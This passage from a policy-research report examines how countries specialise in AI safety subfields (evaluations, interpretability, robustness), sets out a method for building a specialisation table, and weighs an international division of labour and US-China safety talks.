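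Concordia AI also identifies Chinese groups differently from a count by affiliation. Its list of key groups includes a ByteDance team, but *The State of AI Safety in China* omits ByteDance Research, another part of the company, from its map of locations because researchers in the United States did the relevant work. A database that assigns papers by authors' addresses would credit those papers to the United States.

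### Why evaluations are the hardest to count

Papers on evaluations have no distinctive vocabulary, because almost every machine learning paper evaluates something, usually to show that a new method works better than an old one. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so a search for words such as "evaluation", "benchmark" or "test" would return most safety papers. To count evaluations papers properly, a person or a language model has to judge whether the test itself is each paper's main contribution.

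Older datasets rarely make that distinction. CSET's study has no category for evaluations. Its nearest equivalent is a cluster of 781 papers on testing and verifying machine learning systems, which Toner and Acharya placed under robustness. Concordia AI has a separate category for evaluations. In its 2024 report, this includes SALAD-Bench, with more than 200 questions on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenEval, which tests for tendencies such as seeking power. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES tests for Chinese values, such as harmony, alongside standard principles of harmlessness. Each of these tests came with a paper, so it may appear in a bibliometric database.

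Much other evaluation work never becomes a conventional paper. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended their collection of peer-reviewed safety research, they added work from a list of organisations that includes several evaluation specialists, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the non-profits Palisade Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). These organisations publish much of their work on their own websites.

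Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and they often rely on evaluation results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for AI alignment from the AI Security Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and other organisations. None of the listed research had gone through formal peer review, which the paper attributes to how quickly these organisations work.

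Paper counts are likely to miss some Chinese evaluation work, so they could underestimate such work in China as well as in Britain and the United States. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, invited Chinese companies to register for its first safety assessments of 2026. Concordia AI runs a website that tracks the risks of advanced models and publishes quarterly results. A Chinese standards body has issued a 90-page report that describes 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight standards.

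Companies do not always publish the results of the tests they run on models before release. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 of them, and only nine had results available at or before launch. The companies may have tested many more in private. Comparing China with other countries would require the same count for companies elsewhere.

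Companies' published research suggests that they lean towards evaluations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that corporate safety research on generative AI was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, had declined. Commercial need may explain this, since companies, unlike universities, have to test models before selling them. Companies may also be less willing to publish evidence of harm among their own customers, which is more embarrassing than a pre-release test result.

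Unpublished and uncatalogued reports can reverse a country's apparent position. Suppose a country has 2,000 AI papers in a database and 8 of them, or 0.4%, are on evaluations, compared with 0.5% of AI papers worldwide. Its government institute has published another 12 evaluation reports on its website that are not in the database, and organisations in other countries have published 100 such reports.

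| What the analyst counts | Country's evaluation work | World's evaluation work | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the database | 8 of 2,000 | 500 of 100,000 | 0.8 |
| Papers plus this country's reports | 20 of 2,012 | 512 of 100,012 | 1.9 |
| Papers plus all countries' reports | 20 of 2,012 | 612 of 100,112 | 1.6 |

A country can seem to neglect evaluations if the analyst counts only papers, but to specialise in them if the analyst also counts reports. Adding reports only from well-known institutes makes the correction too large. This is a serious risk because an English-speaking analyst will find the UK AI Security Institute's reports more easily than those of an institute that publishes in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

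### A recipe for a subfield table

Anyone with modest programming skills could build the missing table by using ETO's public labels to identify the AI safety articles and OpenAlex to get their abstracts, years and affiliations. All the data should come from the same release.

1. **Define the subfields.** Write a short definition of interpretability, robustness and evaluations, with examples that fall just inside and just outside each one. Add a class for other safety research and another for articles that do not concern safety at all. The last class is for articles that ETO's classifier wrongly labelled as safety.

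2. **Label the articles.** Give a language model the definitions and have it classify the title and abstract of each safety article. For 2019–2024 there are about 56,000 of them. If an article belongs to two subfields, either choose the main one or split the article between them, and use the same rule throughout.

3. **Search for missed articles.** To find safety articles that ETO's classifier missed, search the remaining AI articles for terms such as "sparse autoencoder", "jailbreak" and "dangerous capabilities", then have the language model classify the results. Include some older terms as well, so that the search does not favour countries whose researchers adopted the new vocabulary first.

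4. **Check the labels by country.** Have two people independently read a random sample from each subfield, with enough articles from China, the United States and Europe to compare error rates. A model that recognises American interpretability papers more reliably than Chinese ones would create a difference in specialisation where none exists.

5. **Assign the articles to countries.** Split joint articles among their countries and report what share of each subfield's articles has no known country. This share could be higher for interpretability than for robustness if more interpretability work appears only as preprints.

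6. **Calculate the index.** Work out each country's expected number of articles separately for each year, add up the results and divide its actual number by the total. Repeat the calculation with AI safety articles as the base, and give an interval for every value.

Even a large subfield would be too small to support a ranking of every country. If a fifth of safety articles were about interpretability, there would be about 11,200 of them, or 0.6% of all AI articles. A country would need about 2,500 AI articles over the six years for its expected number of interpretability articles to reach 15. Japan, with 57,389 AI articles, would have an expected number of about 350, so chance would have little effect on its index. Only the largest institutions could have reliable values. If a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's 646 safety articles were about interpretability, its index would still have a margin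 of error of about plus or minus 17%.

Several choices could change the table enough to alter its conclusions.

| Choice | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Count explanations of small models as interpretability | Raises European countries' values for interpretability if the pattern in CSET's data has continued |
| Count attacks on image classifiers as robustness | Raises China's value for robustness |
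| Treat robustness benchmarks as evaluations | Moves countries that publish many benchmarks up in one subfield and down in the other |
| Count joint articles in full | Raises values in subfields with unusually frequent international collaboration |
| Use AI safety instead of all AI as the base | Roughly doubles every Chinese value and lowers every American value by a third |

The effect of changing the base depends on each country's index for AI safety, which is 0.48 for China and 1.49 for the United States. China's AI researchers in general could therefore neglect interpretability even if its safety researchers do not.

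Evaluations should have a second table that includes reports from outside OpenAlex. To build it, an analyst would need a rule for what counts as one report and a list of testing organisations from as many countries as possible, drawn up before looking at how much each one has published. Without that rule, an institute that publishes ten short updates would seem to do ten times as much work as one that publishes the same results in a single document. People who read the relevant languages should search each organisation's website. Until someone does this, it will remain uncertain whether a country leans towards evaluations or away from them, whereas interpretability and robustness can already be measured with existing data.

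## What the patterns imply for an international division of labour

Chinese safety researchers seem to lean towards robustness, and European ones leaned towards interpretability at least until 2020. A funder might conclude that each should do more of what it already does and use the other's results. The argument has four premises:

1. A country's specialisation index shows which areas of safety research its researchers are comparatively best at.
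2. If every country concentrates on those areas, the same number of researchers produces more in total.
3. Every country can use the results, wherever they come from.
4. The extra results are worth more than what countries lose by relying on one another.

Each country should therefore concentrate on the areas where its index is highest and leave the rest to others.

The reasoning resembles Ricardo's example of cloth and wine. Its weakest point is that the index is based on what countries have already produced, whereas Ricardo started from the labour that each good required.

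### When the index picks the wrong country

Suppose two countries, X and Y, do all the world's research on interpretability and robustness, and all papers are equally valuable. X has 100 researchers, each of whom can write one paper a year in either area. Y has 200 researchers. Two of them can write one robustness paper a year, but it takes four to write one interpretability paper a year.

Suppose country X's researchers are better than country Y's at both interpretability and robustness. Each interpretability paper written in Y means two fewer robustness papers there, while in X it means only one fewer. X therefore has a comparative advantage in interpretability, and Y has one in robustness.

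Their funders have other priorities. X's defence ministry worries about attacks on AI systems and pays 80 researchers to work on robustness. Y has a new law that requires companies to explain automated decisions, so its research council pays 160 researchers to work on interpretability. With these papers as the comparison base, X has an index of 1.28 for robustness and 0.53 for interpretability, while Y has 0.53 for robustness and 1.78 for interpretability. The next table compares the results if both countries follow the index with the results if they follow their real advantages.

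| | X's papers | Y's papers | World, interpretability | World, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 interpretability, 80 robustness | 40 interpretability, 20 robustness | 60 | 100 |
| Both follow the index | 100 robustness | 50 interpretability | 50 | 100 |
| Both follow comparative advantage | 100 interpretability | 100 robustness | 100 | 100 |

Following the index costs the world ten interpretability papers and gains nothing. Doing the opposite adds 40.

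A funder could not discover this from the papers alone. They would also need to know how much research time each paper took, and to compare the two areas within each country. Grant records and staff lists could provide rough figures, but some papers are harder than others, and the next paper in an area may take more time than the last if the best people already work there. A small trial is safer than relying on these figures. If country X moves ten researchers from robustness to interpretability and country Y moves twenty the other way, the world gains five interpretability papers and loses no robustness papers.

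The index is a better guide to a country's advantages where researchers choose their own topics and compete for grants, because they have a reason to propose what they do well. China's leaning towards robustness is fairly good evidence of an advantage, since it fits the country's older strength in computer vision. Europe's record in interpretability is weaker evidence if privacy law attracted the funding.

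Costs also depend on policy. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Experiments on very large models are therefore probably harder to run in China for reasons unrelated to researchers' skill, and another change in the rules could alter this again.

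### What countries gain by concentrating

If funders could identify the real advantages, they would have good reasons to use them. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and a group needs enough of them to train students and keep going if one leaves. A country with twelve safety researchers may get more from one group of twelve than from three groups of four.

But concentration can go too far. Suppose only half of X's researchers are suited to interpretability and the others can write just half a paper a year in it. If all 100 switch, X produces 75 interpretability papers and the world has 175 papers. If the less suited half stays in robustness, the world has 200.

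Small countries have the most to gain from a division of labour, because they cannot cover every area. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation built Project Moonshot, a software toolkit for testing AI systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that an international network of safety institutes used Moonshot and a British toolkit, Inspect, in a pilot test. A tool that other countries adopt gives a small country more influence than a few papers in each of several areas would. But a niche may depend on a handful of people, and it loses its value if a larger country releases a better tool.

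Language is probably the best basis for dividing the work among countries. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing language models in many languages requires linguistic and cultural knowledge that no single country has. For example, it is clear even without a specialisation index that Kenya is better placed than Japan to judge a model's answers in Swahili.

Zhou and colleagues found that countries tend to gain specialisations related to those they already have, so concentrating on topics close to existing strengths should also make entry easier. But several countries may have the same strengths. If five are good at computer vision, all five may move into the robustness of image classifiers while none takes up a problem further from its strengths.

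Research is easier to share than traded goods, because every country can read the same paper, while a bottle of Portuguese wine can be drunk only once. In the example, X and Y can both use all 200 papers without exchanging anything, but neither has to contribute. Portugal would stop sending wine if England stopped sending cloth. A country that cuts its safety budget can still read everyone else's papers, so a division of labour in research depends more on promises than trade does.

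Rivals sometimes share results without negotiating anything in return. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method for stopping AI systems from copying themselves without permission might meet the same conditions. Pooling effort in one large project has a more mixed record. ITER, the fusion reactor that rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule.

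### What they lose by relying on others

Independent replication requires some overlap between countries' research. Suppose 20 of X's 100 interpretability papers contain a serious error, and an independent team that repeats a study finds such an error 70% of the time. If Y has left the field, nobody outside X can check these papers. Suppose instead that Y keeps 20 researchers in interpretability, and that repeating a study takes a quarter of the work of an original one. They could then repeat 20 studies a year. If they chose the papers at random, about four would contain a serious error, and Y would catch about three of those. Y would produce ten fewer robustness papers, but the world would still have 190 original papers instead of today's 160, so moderate overlap gives up only part of the gain from specialising.

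Two laboratories in the same country could catch many of each other's mistakes, but they often share funders, former supervisors and access to the same models, so they are more likely to share blind spots than laboratories in different countries. A country that keeps a few specialists of its own also has people who can judge foreign results and apply them to its own systems.

Governments may also want their own evaluators because a minister deciding whether hospitals may use a foreign model will hesitate to rely on tests from the developer's home country, however competent the testers are. Verifiable audits could reduce the need for national testing, because their results come with evidence that a second country can check without repeating the whole test. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep test data private. Even so, a country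 that wants to test for compliance with its own laws will need some evaluators at home.

Unequal access to models is harder to overcome. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, notes that most advanced American models are closed, while Chinese companies promote open ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. Outside researchers anywhere can study the internals of open Chinese models but not those of closed American ones. This may be tolerable for interpretability, because methods developed on open models may work on others. But evaluating a particular model requires access to it, so even a country with the best evaluators could be unable to evaluate any important model.

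Partners may also withhold results, and existing access can end, as ETO's loss of access to Chinese journals shows. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see AI safety talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who expect this have a reason to reveal less. The danger is much smaller between allies, and for basic research that everyone publishes. But it would be reckless for a country to give up its own expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities in return for a rival's promise to share results.

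Despite these objections, countries can still concentrate on different areas, as long as each keeps enough people in the other areas to check the research it receives from abroad, and chooses its own areas using evidence about costs and access as well as the index.

### Areas that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together at acceptable risk. They used four criteria:

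- whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities worldwide
- whether it could help a rival's capabilities in particular
- whether it could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure
- whether it could give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

They applied these to four areas of work and judged the risks as follows.

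| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

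Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its resources, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It mostly confirms what a developer has stated, so it is unlikely to improve anyone's models. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and a partner helping to build verification tools might hide a way to fake compliance in them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. The precedent they cite is from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

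Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who must report one to whom. They receive the lowest risk rating because they mostly record what all parties already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies have used standards to advance their own interests.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. A partner could use the computers to build more capable or deliberately harmful systems, though sharing them would make such use easier to detect.

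Evaluations are difficult to share because testers try to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, and the techniques they use can also help developers. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for false or biased answers more suitable for sharing than tests for biological or cyber weapons, which require specialist knowledge that governments protect.

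The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits, so an area that is safe to share may still not be worth the effort. They also did not rate interpretability or robustness separately, which limits how far the ratings apply to the patterns in national research. By the same criteria, interpretability on open models looks fairly safe because it needs no national secrets, although understanding models better might help people improve them. Robustness is more mixed, because partners can share most defences, but publishing a new attack may help criminals before anyone has a fix.

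A division of labour also avoids some of the risks in the table. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which partners work jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue common goals separately. If each country works at home and publishes its results, nobody can tamper with a partner's computers. Rivals that could never run a joint laboratory might therefore still agree on which topics each will study.

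### Two poles in AI research

Whether results will flow between countries depends partly on who already works with whom. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) traced these links across AI research as a whole. They used OpenAlex data on almost two million AI papers from 1990–2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them, excluding AI papers they could not locate geographically.

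Large countries tend to have more joint papers, just as they have more safety papers, so raw counts of either mislead. In 2021 Italy had 198 joint papers with France and Tunisia had 52, but these made up 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's. To allow for size, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year that kept, on average, each country's number of partners and total number of collaborations but otherwise shuffled the links. They then measured how many standard deviations the real number of joint papers between two countries lay above or below the random average. They did the same for citations between countries.

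By this measure, the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries in 2017–2021, and China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with historical links, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two did not have unusually strong ties with each other. Between 2000 and 2021, both their collaborations and their mutual citations fell steadily further below expected levels. Other productive countries moved in different directions over the same period.

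| Movement, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

The table shows only the direction in which countries moved. India, for example, moved away from the United States but still collaborated with it unusually often in 2017–2021. Some placements also depend on the method. When Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a variant of the random networks, Australia moved towards both poles and Russia moved away from the United States.

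Bucknall and colleagues describe the same relationship more hopefully, reporting that Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers and kept that position in the following years. Both accounts can be true, because in AI research as a whole, China and the United States have had more joint papers than any other pair since 2008, but the number has grown more slowly than expected from their size.

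Calling this polarisation may overstate the role of politics. Gallo and colleagues found that the largest producers were mostly moving apart, including those within Europe. Britain, Germany, Italy and France collaborated unusually often with smaller neighbours but not with each other, which a technological cold war does not explain. Large research systems may find more partners at home. Rivalry could still have widened the gap between China and the United States, but the random networks cannot separate its effect from those of distance, language or size.

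The data also end in 2021 and cover all AI research, so links in safety research may look different today. If they look similar, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel are the natural go-betweens in a division of labour that includes both poles. But they do not seem to specialise in safety. Of the four whose indices can be calculated from ETO's data, only Canada has one above 1, and only slightly.

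### Division by agreement and division by accident

A map of national specialisations can look like a division of labour even if nobody planned one. Unless all countries are exactly average, every area will have its "specialists", even areas in which almost nobody works.

China could focus more on robustness, and Europe more on interpretability, without either knowing what the other was doing. Such an unplanned division of labour can be useful, but no country has committed to maintaining it. A country that happens to do most of the work in an area can stop without warning, and no other country will have prepared to take over.

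A deliberate division of labour would leave different evidence. Countries would reach an agreement before their research changed, and at least one would cut back in an area because another had promised to cover it. A serious agreement would name a lead country for each area and a second country to check its work. It would also commit the lead to publishing its results and giving notice before withdrawing.

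The closest thing to such an arrangement is the network of national safety institutes that tried out the British and Singaporean toolkits. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference, demonstrated testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents. The network also completed its first guidance on best practice.

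This cooperation is mainly on evaluations, and much of it aims to have institutes do the same work in the same way. The American and British institutes have likewise tested models together instead of dividing them up. This overlap makes sense in a young science, because institutes can hardly rely on one another's tests before they agree on what a good test is. Common methods could later let them divide the testing by language or type of risk.

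The pilot test shows how an unplanned division of labour can become an agreed one. Britain and Singapore each had a testing toolkit, and the network used both. According to Bucknall and colleagues, neither toolkit came out of international cooperation.

Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as one of the riskier areas for rivals to share. The network's focus on them is easier to understand because China is not a member and most of the members are allies or close partners. China did take part in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a review of existing research by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, but a shared review of published work carries little risk.

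### Talks between China and the United States

The two governments have talked about AI safety mainly as a matter of diplomacy and defence. They held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow, they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks.

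China and the United States held their first talks on AI in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, but the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026", as the Chinese government does.

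Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on November 11 that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the dialogue as established and said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

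Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so the exact commitment is uncertain. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions a new session of the AI dialogue, and it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

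None of these announcements assigns research to either country, and the political conditions for doing so are poor. The Associated Press reported in September that American officials accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models, while Chinese officials accuse the United States of trying to monopolise the industry. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the agency that a formal agreement might be "near impossible", but that the leaders could create political space for cooperation by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

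The incident channel could be a modest start, because it is the kind of work that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky. To use it, the two sides will need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious one must be to require a warning, and what the warning should contain. Researchers in each country could develop these definitions separately and then compare them, without giving the other side access to a laboratory or a model.
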